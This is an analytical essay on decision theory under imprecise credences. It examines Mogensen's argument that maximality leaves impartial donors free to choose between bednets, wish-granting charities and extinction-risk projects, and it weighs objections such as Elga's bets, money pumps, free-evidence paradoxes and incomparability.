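The philosopher Peter Singer thinks donors who want to do the most good will choose the nets, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Theron Pummer and Joe Horton argue that even people who are free to give nothing must, if they give, choose the charity that helps most, unless they have a special reason to favour another. Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about doing the most good, counting everyone impartially, need not prefer the nets to Make-A-Wish or the reverse.

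### From bednets to extinction

Saving a life is better than granting a wish if their other effects are equal, but they may not be. As in Greaves's bednet example, saving children also changes the size of the population. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children's lives now makes the future population smaller. Many studies find that lower birth rates offset the lives saved, while others find that they offset only some of them, and the methods differ so much that it's hard to draw a firm conclusion. A larger population would put more strain on the natural world but also produce more inventions.

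Changes in the environment and in the pace of technology presumably affect the risk of human extinction at least slightly. On the usual assumptions about the future, even a tiny effect matters a great deal. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth 10^20 lives. If we assume a more modest 10^24 future lives, a change of 10^-24 in the probability of extinction matters as much as one child's life. Nobody can say whether $4,500 worth of nets raises or lowers the probability by that much.

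Mogensen calls it naive to make a best guess about each effect and work out an expected value, because he thinks the evidence is too incomplete and conflicting to support precise guesses. If the donor has a credal set instead, it will plausibly contain at least one function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value, perhaps because the nets slightly raise the risk of extinction, and maximality then permits either gift.

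This argument applies even if we are sure the future will be good. Bostrom's figures assume that survival is enormously valuable, but the donor can't tell which charity makes survival more likely.

### The weight that maximality has to carry

Besides the earlier objections to E-admissibility and the worst-case rule, Mogensen cites a result by the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. In some series of choices, the worst-case rule requires people to pay to avoid free information. Maximality permits this in the same cases but never requires it. Mogensen admits that maximality has faults too, and claims only that he knows of no rule that is better overall.

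Mogensen therefore claims only that we can't rule out maximality and that we should avoid conclusions inconsistent with it. But the same caution applies to single credences and averaging, which we can't rule out either, and on those views a donor will almost always have to prefer one charity to the other. So Mogensen has found a gap in the case for the nets, but he hasn't proved that donors are free to choose. This fits his own conclusion that we lack a compelling decision theory that takes both the long term and our uncertainty seriously and still supports the usual priorities.

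The gap was still open in 2026. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) describe an Effective Altruism Forum competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's related argument from unawareness. The 76 essays submitted did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, who included Mogensen. He agreed with one prizewinner that maximality's sensitivity to outlying functions is a serious concern. But he wasn't sure how to understand a rule that gives answers in degrees, since whether the donor should prefer the nets seems to be a yes-or-no question.

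The other weak point is the width of the credal set. Mogensen says he can't prove that a rational donor's set must include a function that favours Make-A-Wish. One proposal says our credences should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, but Joyce's example of a symmetrical urn of biased coins refutes it. Even if we had a good theory of how evidence fixes the set, we might be unable to apply it, because people aren't always in a position to know what their evidence is. Mogensen concedes that his argument therefore rests largely on an appeal to intuition, though he thinks the intuition is forceful and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who reject it.

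For the two charities, this seems fair. The set is divided if it contains even one function on which the nets do slightly worse for humanity's prospects than the wishes do, by as little as 10^-24, and we would need remarkable knowledge to exclude every such function. The foundation's case requires a stronger assumption, because its project raises the probability of survival by a full percentage point. The set is then divided only if it contains a function on which the whole future is bad on average. Someone could share Mogensen's intuition about the nets and reasonably deny that the set contains such a function.

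### More than two charities

Donors can choose among thousands of charities, and a third option can rule out one of the first two. Suppose the credal set has just two functions. The malaria charity is worth 3 on one and 0 on the other, while Make-A-Wish is worth 1 on both. Maximality permits giving to either. Now add a charity worth 2 on both functions. Maximality then forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, because the new charity is better on both functions, but still permits giving to the malaria charity, which is better than the new one on the first function. Mogensen guesses that no such charity exists among GiveWell's top recommendations, because their long-run effects are as hard to judge as the malaria charity's.

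E-admissibility makes the difficulty worse for Make-A-Wish. If the nets do harm on some function because they increase the population and a larger population is bad, then on that function family planning programmes should do much more good than a day as a superhero. For every way in which the nets might do harm, some other project probably targets that harm directly, so Make-A-Wish may not be best on any function. E-admissibility would then forbid it, while maximality would permit it as long as no single rival was better on every function. Mogensen isn't sure that such rivals exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or made things worse.

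Being best on some function is also only a weak reason to choose an option. Clifton, another of the judges, gives the example of someone deciding whether to keep working for a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be best on one function but terrible on another, on which the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Aldred and Tremlett quote his view that such weak support shouldn't override other plausible moral considerations.

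### Two reasons to doubt a project against extinction

A donor who accepts all this might give up on bednets and support projects aimed directly at reducing extinction risk, such as warning people about the dangers of synthetic biology or artificial intelligence. Mogensen is sceptical because he thinks we have no good evidence that such projects work and don't expect to get any, not because the future may be bad. People have deliberately tried to shape the long-run future only since the Enlightenment, the results take too long for anyone to see, and we have to rely on intuitive guesses of a kind that have often proved wrong when checked. He expects maximality won't require an impartial donor to support these projects, though he says the question needs more study.

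This is doubt about efficacy, meaning whether a project makes survival more likely. Doubt about the sign of the future, meaning whether it will be good or bad, is a separate problem, because an effective project could still do harm in expectation if the future will be bad. Jim Buhler argues in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* (2025) that Mogensen understates how uncertain we are, because he leaves out what aliens might do if humans weren't here and important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. The question about aliens bears mainly on the sign of the future.

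Mogensen's doubt about efficacy seems too strong for some projects. We can't observe how a project affects the next million years, but we don't need to in order to know whether it makes extinction less likely this century. Astronomers can count the large asteroids they have found and estimate how many are left. Public health agencies can test protective equipment in ordinary outbreaks. This evidence is indirect, because humanity has never gone extinct. Awareness campaigns, Mogensen's example, are harder to defend, because a warning about engineered pathogens might also reach somebody who wants to make one.

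Poor evidence can count against a project even if there is no chance that it will backfire. Suppose the future is certain to be good and the project raises the probability of survival by between zero and 0.01, depending on the credence function. On the function where the effect is zero, the project is no better than leaving the money unspent, so maximality doesn't require it. If the money would do even a little good elsewhere, the project is worse than that alternative on the same function.

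### Multiplying the two ranges

So far, the running example has assumed that the foundation's project works. It raises the probability of survival by d = 0.01 on every function, and only the value of survival, v, varies, from −0.2 to +0.4. Suppose now that the project might also backfire, so that d ranges from −0.002 to +0.01. On each function, the change in expected value is d × v. If the credal set allows every combination of the two, the extremes of the product must lie among the four combinations of endpoints:

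- 0.01 × 0.4 = +0.004, if the project works and the future is good;
- 0.01 × (−0.2) = −0.002, if the project works and the future is bad;
- −0.002 × 0.4 = −0.0008, if the project backfires and the future is good;
- −0.002 × (−0.2) = +0.0004, if the project backfires and the future is bad.

The result runs from −0.002 to +0.004, the same range as when the foundation was sure that the project worked. The risk of backfiring doesn't widen the range here, because the largest possible loss comes from a project that succeeds in preserving a bad future.

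The foundation might pay for research to narrow either range. Suppose research on the project could show that the project raises the probability of survival by at least 0.005. Suppose also that research on the future could show that survival is worth at least +0.1, which corresponds to a credence of 0.55 in a good future.

| What the research settles | Range for d | Range for v | Change in expected value |
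|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.002 to +0.01 | −0.2 to +0.4 | −0.002 to +0.004 |
| The project works | +0.005 to +0.01 | −0.2 to +0.4 | −0.002 to +0.004 |
| The future is good on average | −0.002 to +0.01 | +0.1 to +0.4 | −0.0008 to +0.004 |
| Both | +0.005 to +0.01 | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.0005 to +0.004 |

Only the last row is positive throughout. When every combination is possible, a product has a definite sign only if both factors do, so narrowing one range is enough only if the other is already on one side of zero. Someone who is confident that the future will be good still needs evidence that the project works. The foundation in the original example is already confident of that, so it needs evidence about the future, and another trial of the project won't help. The bednet donor's choice would remain open even if the future were certain to be good, because the nets could raise or lower humanity's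 chance of survival.

If the project has a separate benefit, narrowing one range can be enough to settle whether it is worthwhile. Suppose it also does 0.001 units of good whatever happens to humanity. The third row then runs from +0.0002 to +0.005, so the project is worthwhile on every function, while the second row still starts at −0.001. With these figures, learning that the future is good on average would help the foundation more than learning that the project works, because backfiring could lower the chance of survival by only a fifth as much as success could raise it. If backfiring could lower it by as much as success could raise it, the worst loss in the third row would be −0.004 before adding the separate benefit, and learning only about the future would leave the foundation far from knowing whether the project is worthwhile.

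The two ranges may also be linked, perhaps because both depend mainly on how competent human institutions are. On the most pessimistic function, the project backfires and the future is bad. On the most optimistic, the project works and the future is good, and d and v rise together in a straight line between the two. The change in expected value is then positive at both ends, +0.0004 and +0.004. It is positive at the pessimistic end because the project accidentally makes a bad future less likely. On some functions in the middle, the project works slightly and the future is slightly bad, but the largest loss on any of them is only 0.00005, a fortieth of the loss when every combination is possible. A side benefit of 0.0001 would then be enough to give the project positive expected value on every function.

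The opposite link is just as easy to imagine. If the powerful governments that could prevent extinction are also the ones most likely to become permanent tyrannies, the project is most effective on the functions that give survival the lowest value. So two people could agree on both ranges and still disagree about the project, because they disagree about which values in one range go with which values in the other.

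### Is the conclusion less believable than the premises?

Many people will trust their belief that the malaria charity does more good than Make-A-Wish more than they trust any philosophical claim about imprecise credences. Mogensen has some sympathy with them. He is inclined to believe that the usual priorities of effective altruism are all correct, and he believes many things despite sceptical arguments he can't answer. He suggests that this may be another such case, but doesn't expect that to persuade anyone who already doubts those priorities.

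The philosopher Richard Chappell defends this kind of reply in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), which is mainly about DiGiovanni's argument. Nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that the external world exists, yet it would be silly to stop believing in it. Chappell thinks we should likewise be more confident that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true. For example, we can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would be bad for the world, and he thinks any argument that stops us from recognising this has gone badly wrong.

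Probability theory gives the reply some force. Mogensen's argument needs four premises: long-run effects dominate, credences are imprecise, the credal set is wide enough, and maximality is the right rule. Someone who is 80% confident in each of these, given the ones before, should be only about 41% confident in all four. But the premises together entail that the donor need not prefer the nets, so this person should be at least 41% confident in that conclusion and can't also be 90% sure that the donor must prefer them. Someone who holds all these confidence levels has to lower at least one, and the calculation doesn't determine which.

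Chappell also offers a positive reason to prefer the nets. He proposes that actions that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. If this is right, saving a child is some evidence of good effects later, and the functions that favour Make-A-Wish should get less weight or be left out of the set.

The principle's implications for extinction are less clear. Human extinction would kill billions of people, which looks bad in the short run, but an impartial donor also has to count the suffering of farmed animals. One critic, replying to Chappell, points out that if these animals outweigh the people, the visible effects of human survival are bad, and the principle would count in favour of extinction. Chappell presumably doesn't want that conclusion, so the critic infers that he must treat the principle as one consideration among many, in which case it becomes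 part of the conflicting evidence that made the problem hard.

The same critic questions whether we should trust intuitions about total consequences at all. We can trust our judgement that jumping off a cliff is usually fatal, because people who thought otherwise tended not to survive. No such process has corrected our judgements about what a nuclear war would do to the universe over millions of years, including futures in which the survivors become more peaceful or aliens with better values take our place. Nuclear war seems terrible for immediate reasons, such as the people it would burn to death, and we may wrongly treat our horror at these as evidence about its total consequences.

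DiGiovanni makes the related point that saying one action has better total consequences summarizes a comparison of all those consequences, so we can't be more justified in the verdict than in the comparison. He contrasts this with perception, where we may see directly that something is so. Chappell replies that one can raise the same doubt about any philosophical belief, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future. He thinks that at some point we have to judge which of the competing claims is more credible.

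Chappell is right that every argument starts from some judgement we don't defend. But the judgement that the nets have better total consequences looks like a poor starting point, because most people who share it have never thought about the nets' effects on population or extinction, and might well keep it whatever they learned about those effects. They may instead be sure that a donor should save a child from malaria before paying for a wish, which they can believe without any view about the next million years. The reply is even weaker against doubt about whether the future will be good or bad. To use it there, we would have to be surer that human survival is good for all sentient beings, over all of time, than we are of the premises that leave the question open, and philosophers who have thought hard about survival disagree about whether it is good in this sense.

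## Is it acceptable that both choices are permitted?

Maximality permits the foundation either to fund its project against extinction or to leave the money idle. Some people find that hard to believe, but their disbelief doesn't explain what is wrong with the rule. Philosophers have tried to explain it by describing choices in which a person who follows a permissive rule ends up doing something that looks foolish.

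### Two good bets, both declined

Elga's pair of bets can be about any uncertain proposition, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know about both in advance. You decide whether to take A, then immediately whether to take B, and learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

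If your credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8, A has an expected value between −$5 and +$12.50, and B between −$7.50 and +$10. Maximality therefore lets you decline A and then lets you decline B. But declining both leaves you $5 worse off than taking both, whatever the weather, and you could have seen that beforehand. Elga claims that a perfectly rational person would take at least one of the bets, though not necessarily both, since someone who is nearly sure of rain should take only B. Anyone with a single credence in rain will find at least one bet worth taking, because A is worth taking below 0.6 and B above 0.4.

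A stricter rule would avoid the problem. For example, you could bet as if your credence were 0.45, the midpoint of your range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga thinks it would be odd for the evidence to fix a precise price if it can't fix a precise credence. He concludes that perfectly rational credences are always single numbers. When Vasco Grilo shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, he gave this conclusion as his reason for not worrying about the argument from unawareness.

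The foundation can lose something it already has in a similar way. Suppose it has promised its money to a clinic that will do 0.0001 units of good whatever happens to humanity. It can move the money to the project against extinction, which changes expected value by between −0.0021 and +0.0039, so maximality permits the move. Later it can cancel the project and leave the money idle, which changes expected value by between −0.004 and +0.002, so maximality permits that too. The foundation has now given up the clinic and gained nothing, an outcome that is worse by 0.0001 on every function in its credal set. Philosophers call such a series of swaps a money pump, because someone who kept offering them could keep taking the foundation's resources.

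No single credence would lead to both swaps, because leaving the clinic has positive expected value only if the credence in a good future is above 0.505, and cancelling the project does only if that credence is below 0.5.

One reply is that the foundation should plan ahead. It can keep the clinic, switch to the project and stay there, or switch twice. If it compares these as whole plans, then on every credence function switching twice is worse than keeping the clinic, so maximality forbids switching twice. Maximality likewise forbids the plan of declining both bets.

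The plan is difficult to carry out because, by the time the foundation can cancel the project, the clinic is no longer available, and maximality applied to the remaining options still permits cancelling. Under some rules, people can predict what they will do later and work backwards. Mogensen notes that a follower of the worst-case rule who does this takes both of Elga's bets. She knows that if she takes A, she will also take B, because the two together guarantee $5, and that if she declines A, she will decline B as too risky. So she is choosing between $5 and nothing. She could not make this prediction under maximality, because it permits taking or declining B whatever she did about A.

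Another reply is that what we may do now can depend on what we did before. The foundation could adopt a further rule against taking any option that is worse, on every function, than one it has already given up. After leaving the clinic, it could fund the project but couldn't let the money lie idle. A drawback is that two foundations with the same beliefs, aims and options today could be permitted different things only because one of them once had a clinic, which is strange if all that matters is what happens from now on.

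We could also accept each choice as rational and criticise only the series. As Mogensen points out, anyone who calls it irrational to decline both bets then has to deny that a series of acts is rational whenever each act in it is. This is fairly easy to deny, since a student can have a good enough reason for taking each evening off and still be foolish to take off every evening before an exam. Levi went further and accepted that a rational person may decline both bets, since nothing obliges us to act on the same probability function in two separate decisions. Elga finds this implausible but says he has no additional argument against it. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also disputes Elga's case against ranges of probabilities.

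The money pump shows that someone with a range of credences can't make each choice without regard to their earlier ones. A foundation that changes its mind every year about whether survival is worth paying for will waste its money on any view of the future. But the argument doesn't favour either original choice. Keeping the clinic and switching permanently to the project are both still permissible, because each is better than the other on some credence function in the range.

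### Better off not knowing

People with a single credence never have a reason to avoid free evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at it before deciding can't lower the expected value of their decision. They can always ignore what they learn, and they may learn something that lets them choose better.

The theorem doesn't hold for ranges. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and you can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

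Your credence in black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Suppose you then learn which urn the coin toss selected. That urn could contain any number of black marbles from zero to ten, so your credence in black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value to the range from −1 to 3. This is dilation, as with the oracle's coin. If you follow the worst-case rule, you will then refuse the bet, whichever urn it was, and end up with nothing. If you foresee this, you will pay any amount up to 1 to avoid being told.

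Under maximality, someone who knows the urn may either take the bet or refuse it. If she expects to refuse it, she may pay to stay ignorant. But she may also plan to take the bet whatever she learns, and then the information does her no harm. Maximality never requires her to pay, and Bradley and Steele cite earlier work showing that no rule for imprecise credences does better. They see a conflict between three claims: that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, that it isn't irrational to have imprecise credences, and that every plausible rule for imprecise credences sometimes allows such payments. They resolve it by favoring rules that only permit the payment over rules that require it.

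We can build a case like this for the foundation. A new programme would do 0.0001 units of good for certain. It also has a known 50% chance of raising the probability of survival by 0.01 and a known 50% chance of lowering it by 0.01. These effects cancel on every function, so the programme is worth 0.0001, and under maximality the foundation must choose it over doing nothing. Then someone offers the foundation a free review that will show which effect the programme would have. If it would raise the probability of survival, the programme is worth between −0.0019 and +0.0041. If it would lower it, the programme is worth between −0.0039 and +0.0021. Either way, after the review the foundation may turn down a programme that it had to accept before.

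The review is not harmful under any single function. At p = 0.7, the foundation should run the programme only if it makes survival more likely, and a policy of doing so is worth 0.00205 instead of 0.0001. At p = 0.4, it should run the programme only if it makes survival less likely, and that policy is worth 0.00105. The review is worth having under both functions, but the best way to use its answer differs. The danger is that the foundation might turn the programme down whatever the review finds, and it can rule this out in advance.

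### When the outcomes can't be compared

So far, the foundation has been undecided because of its beliefs. It could also be undecided because two outcomes are incomparable in value, even when both are fully known. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss the philosopher Caspar Hare's puzzle about such outcomes.

Suppose you could become a lawyer or a poet. You prefer neither career to the other, and an extra dollar of salary wouldn't change that. You can choose between two coin tosses. With the plain toss, heads makes you a lawyer and tails a poet. With the sweetened toss, heads makes you a poet and tails a lawyer, with an extra dollar either way. Hare calls this opaque sweetening because you can't see which career the dollar will come with.

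It seems obvious that you should choose the sweetened toss, because it gives you the same chances of the same careers with more money. This principle is called stochastic dominance. But however the coin lands, you won't prefer what the sweetened toss gives you to what the plain toss would have given you. If it lands heads, for instance, you get a poet's life and a dollar instead of a lawyer's life, and you have no preference between these. A principle called statewise maximality therefore implies that you needn't prefer the sweetened toss. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* reports that Hare cautiously sides with the view that we should look only at the chances of each outcome. It argues that the usual objection to his view is too quick, but that the view has worse problems.

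People who defend statewise maximality often appeal to deference. They argue that you know you would have no preference if you were fully informed, so you have no reason to have one now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always defer in this way. If one ticket pays an extra dollar on heads and another pays it on tails, you should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you wouldn't be if you were fully informed. They look instead at the reasons for wanting each career. Both tosses give you the same chance of a fulfilling life, and the sweetened toss pays more on average, so everything you care about is either equal between the two or favours the sweetened toss.

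This puzzle doesn't arise if the incomparability comes only from a credal set. Suppose the plain toss has the foundation fund its project on heads and do nothing on tails. The sweetened toss has it do nothing on heads and fund the project on tails, with a side benefit of 0.0001 either way. The sweetened toss has an expected value 0.0001 higher on every probability function in the set, so maximality requires it, as does stochastic dominance. The appeal to deference also fails, because a fully informed foundation would know whether the future will be good and would no longer be undecided.

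Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, go further and argue that outcomes are never incomparable in value. Their argument rests mainly on two principles about lotteries, which assign each possible outcome a definite probability.

- **Negative Dominance:** one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
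- **Personal Good:** if everyone has the same probability of existing in both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones, that lottery is better.

A person has "better prospects", in the strict sense used here, if they have at least as high a probability of reaching every level of welfare and a higher probability of reaching some level. The argument works for single lives, such as an artist's and a banker's, and also for whole populations. Suppose that for each of two distant civilisations, surviving and dying out are incomparable in value, whatever happens to the other, and that a small improvement in one person's life doesn't change this. A fair coin decides what happens.

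| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | The first civilisation survives and the second dies out | The second civilisation survives and the first dies out |
| Lottery 2 | Both survive, and one person is slightly better off | Both die out |

Everyone who might live has a one-half chance of existing in either lottery, and one person has a better life in Lottery 2, so Personal Good implies that Lottery 2 is better. But each outcome of Lottery 2 differs from each outcome of Lottery 1 mainly in whether one civilisation survives. If that makes every such pair of outcomes incomparable, Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 isn't better. Anyone who thinks that survival and extinction are incomparable in this way, as someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry might, has to give up Personal Good or Negative Dominance.

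Tarsney and colleagues think Negative Dominance is the most natural principle to give up, and Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample to it. Suppose you can take a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the fixed job in both respects. It is reasonable to prefer the fixed job to the toss even if you don't prefer it to either job the toss could give you.

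Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, explains why one might hesitate. Mira collects both things. She has no preference between keeping what she has, trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. If a coin toss decides between the two trades, she gains one marble and one matchstick on average. But it seems odd that she should want the toss if she has no preference among the three options. Lederman at first thought it obvious that she needn't want it. He came to see a puzzle when he found that she must want it if she satisfies Independence, the standard principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which is better. A companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), develops the conflict and explores a theory that rejects Independence instead.

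None of this refutes imprecise credences. The running example gives every outcome a definite value, so no two outcomes are incomparable and the proof doesn't apply. Tarsney and colleagues also show, with some extra assumptions, that if all outcomes are comparable, then so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. But a project whose outcomes have only a range of probabilities isn't a lottery in their sense.

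One could try to rebuild the argument with bets instead of outcomes. A blog post, *shady gambles* (2008), imagines a coin toss that commits you to Elga's Bet A on heads and to Bet B on tails. It argues from the game's appeal that we may not turn down a better-than-even bet. On every function, the toss has an expected value of $2.50, half of the $5 that the two bets guarantee together. Maximality therefore requires you to prefer the toss to not betting, even though it doesn't require you to prefer either bet to not betting.

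This would violate Negative Dominance if the bets were outcomes, but it isn't odd. On every function, at least one of the bets is worth more than nothing, and only which one varies. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle for defenders of incomparability that allows this. On every admissible way of completing the ranking, it requires some outcome of the better lottery to beat some outcome of the other, but which outcome does so can vary. So their argument counts against the view that survival and extinction are incomparable in value, but hardly at all against merely being unsure how likely a good future is.

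### One dissenting function

Suppose that new arguments moved the foundation's credence in a good future to a range from 0.499 to 0.99. Its project would then change expected value by between −0.00002 and +0.0098. Maximality would still permit the foundation to do nothing, as it did when the top of the range was 0.7, even though the largest possible gain would now be 490 times the largest possible loss. But if a slight further argument raised the bottom of the range from 0.499 to 0.501, maximality would require the foundation to fund the project.

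A precise credence also has a threshold, at one half. But near that threshold the options have almost the same expected value, so being on the wrong side of it makes little difference. Under maximality, the verdict can change at a point where, on most of the functions, the options differ greatly in expected value.

Defenders of maximality can reply that a function belongs in the credal set only if the evidence doesn't favour some other function over it. If the function that assigns 0.499 is less credible than the rest, it should never have been in the set. Otherwise, it is an outlier only because its number is at one end of the range, which is no reason to discount it. Pointing out that most functions disagree with it doesn't help either, because there is no natural way to count the functions in a set and, as we saw, any weights would be arbitrary.

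This reply works if each function either clearly belongs in the set or clearly doesn't. But if the edges of the set are vague, there may be no fact about whether the foundation is free to do nothing. Some critics of maximality therefore want a rule under which options can be supported to different degrees.

A good rule of this kind is hard to find. A simple one ranks options by the midpoint of their range of expected values. Suppose three functions value option A at 4, 0 and 0, and option B at 1, 1 and 1. The midpoints are 2 and 1, so A ranks higher. Now suppose the same functions assign −2, −2 and 4 to something elsewhere in the universe that the choice can't affect. The totals are then 2, −2 and 4 for A and −1, −1 and 5 for B, with midpoints of 1 and 2, so B ranks higher. The worst-case rule had a similar fault. We could avoid it by taking the midpoint of the differences between the options,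 but for the foundation that amounts to acting on a single credence of 0.55.

The objection is strongest against someone whose range includes values below one half only because of an argument they find barely credible. But the foundation's range includes such values because of arguments about animal suffering, digital minds and indifferent future people, which thoughtful people find about as persuasive as the arguments on the other side. Anyone who claims that the foundation must fund the project would have to show that these arguments are weaker than they seem, and no decision rule can show that.

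### If reducing the risk is optional, so is raising it

If only impartial value counts, maximality also permits the foundation to raise the risk of extinction. Many people who could accept that the foundation is permitted to leave its money unspent will find this much harder to accept.

The same problem arises with precise credences. In the running example, a precise credence of 0.49 would make raising extinction risk compulsory, whereas maximality would make it compulsory only if every credence function favoured it. It is still disturbing that nothing in the calculation makes raising the risk wrong.

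The obvious answer is that we have a duty not to kill. Someone who raises the probability of imminent extinction by 0.01 kills 80 million people in expectation. But this duty settles the matter only if it limits how we may pursue good results. If the deaths were just one more harm to weigh against the benefits, they would be far too few to decide it. On the most pessimistic credence function, raising the risk gains 0.002 of the value of a good future, equivalent to 2 × 10^21 lives if a good future contains 10^24.

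A duty not to kill rules out the most shocking permission, to raise the risk of extinction. But it doesn't settle whether the foundation may leave the risk as it is, because leaving money idle kills nobody. The duty also doesn't cover every way of ending humanity. Suppose the foundation could persuade people everywhere to stop having children, so that the last generation died peacefully in old age. This would kill nobody, so anyone who thinks it would be terrible needs another reason to object.

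The interests of people alive today may also count against inaction, if we owe them something that we don't have to weigh against the value of the far future. A government has a duty to protect its citizens from a pandemic whatever it thinks about the next million years. If the foundation has a similar duty, it has a reason to fund its project, which would save 80 million lives in expectation. Saving that many lives with bednets would cost $360 billion, at the earlier estimate of $4,500 each.

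That is a good reason to fund the project, but it isn't the reason extinction seemed special. In Parfit's comparison, the step from killing 99% of people to killing everyone would now matter only because another 80 million people die, and preventing the smaller catastrophe would be almost as important as preventing extinction. Anyone who makes this argument also needs to explain why we may act on what we owe to the living when we can't tell whether the total effects are good or bad. One attempt is bracketing, which sets aside the effects we can't judge.

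Permitting both choices also allows people to work against each other. Imagine two foundations with the same range of credences. One pays to raise the probability of survival from 0.80 to 0.81, and the other pays to lower it back to 0.80. Maximality permits each act considered separately, but together they achieve nothing. If each foundation had paid for a clinic instead, the world would be better by 0.0002 on every credence function in their range. So the foundations have a reason to agree not to work against each other.

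Cooperation is a reason not to raise extinction risk in practice, because most people want humanity to continue, and somebody who worked against that would waste other people's efforts and lose their help with everything else. It doesn't favour survival as such, since it would count against funding the project if most people were convinced that the future would be terrible. The foundation can use cooperation to decide which side not to oppose, but the answer then depends on what other people want, and they may be no better than the foundation at judging whether the future will be good.

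## Can learning, mixing projects or setting effects aside give a firmer answer?

According to the argument from option value, someone who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive long enough to find out. Later generations may be better placed than people today to judge. They may know which animals and machines can suffer, and they will see how their own civilisation has turned out. If it is doing more harm than good, they can change it or end it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

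To see when it works, let r be the probability that survivors who are heading for a bad future notice in time and end it, which gives it the same value as extinction, zero. The value of survival is then

pV − (1 − p)(1 − r)W.

If r is 1, survivors stop every bad future, and survival is better than extinction on every function that gives a good future any chance at all. In the running example, the most pessimistic function has p = 0.4 and V = W = 1, so survival is better only if 0.4 is greater than 0.6 × (1 − r), which requires r to exceed one third. If survivors could turn a bad future into an equally good one, r would only have to exceed one sixth. If they could only end bad futures, and had a 10% chance of ending a good one by mistake, r would have to exceed 0.4.

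Even one third may be hard to reach, because r is the chance of correction in bad futures, and those are mostly futures where nobody able and willing to correct them is in charge. Suppose that, on the pessimistic function, such people are in charge in 45 futures out of 100. If they were spread evenly across good and bad futures, they would correct 45% of the bad ones, and survival would be worth 0.4 − 0.33 = +0.07. But good futures are probably good because such people run them. If 40 of the 45 are the good futures, only 5 of the 60 bad ones get corrected. Then r is one twelfth, and survival is worth 0.4 − 0.55 = −0.15.

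Option value therefore helps most with futures that go wrong through an honest mistake. A civilisation that wrongly believed its digital workers felt nothing might want to learn the truth and act on it. Option value helps much less with futures under permanent tyranny, or those where people know about the suffering and don't care.

### Waiting for better evidence

The foundation could also hold its money while it studies whether the future will be good or bad. Suppose the study is right with probability q in either case, and the foundation funds the project only if the study finds that the future will be good. The expected gain is 0.01 × (p + q − 1), compared with 0.01 × (2p − 1) for funding the project immediately. Studying first is better than doing nothing if q is greater than 1 − p, and better than funding the project now if q is greater than p. For both to hold for every p from 0.4 to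 0.7, the study has to be right more than 70% of the time. Maximality would then require the foundation to wait, provided the delay doesn't reduce the project's effect too much. If the study is right 90% of the time, the reduction has to be less than a third.

It's hard to see how anyone could establish that a study of the next million years is 70% accurate. If its accuracy, q, might be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, waiting is no longer better on every function.

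DiGiovanni discusses a broader strategy of giving later people who share our values more money, knowledge or influence. He thinks the ambitious forms, such as building a movement or spreading values, face the same problem as direct attempts to shape the future, because "how much power our values will have" depends on a network of causes, some too far off to forecast.

DiGiovanni also doubts modest forms of waiting, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. Other donors might copy the saver and miss a project that couldn't wait. Researching a question makes it more prominent in the researcher's mind, which may lead them to choose a worse project than they otherwise would have. These stories sound far-fetched, and he admits that they can seem like nitpicking. But he argues that we notice the intended benefit first and have no good way to weigh it against everything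 else. This defeats the case for waiting only if the side effects could plausibly be as large as the benefit, which is harder to believe of a small research grant than of a worldwide movement.

In a forum discussion, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a commenter asks why we should expect to be less clueless later if we are clueless now, and points out that a richer decision-maker can make a bigger mistake. *The Learning Trap* (2026) tests the value of learning by simulating agents with different attitudes to uncertainty. One respondent to that essay accepts that an agent with enough time does better by exploring first and then using what it learns than by sticking to what it already knows. But nobody knows how much time humanity has, and if it is short, the harm done while exploring might outweigh the gains.

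### Combining projects

Instead of waiting, the foundation could pair its survival project with another project that makes the future better if humanity survives. Suppose it can also support courts and free elections, and that this raises the probability of a good future by 0.002 on every function. Call this the institutions project. If the foundation funds both, survival has a probability of 0.81 and a value of 2(p + 0.002) − 1, so the package gains

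0.01 × (2p − 1) + 0.81 × 0.004

compared with doing nothing.

| Funded | Gain at p = 0.4 | Gain at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival project only | −0.0020 | +0.0040 |
| Institutions project only | +0.0032 | +0.0032 |
| Both | +0.00124 | +0.00724 |

The package beats doing nothing on every function. If the two projects come only as a bundle, perhaps because one agency does both, maximality therefore requires the foundation to fund the bundle. Hedging can thus make a project that is optional on its own part of a package that the foundation must fund.

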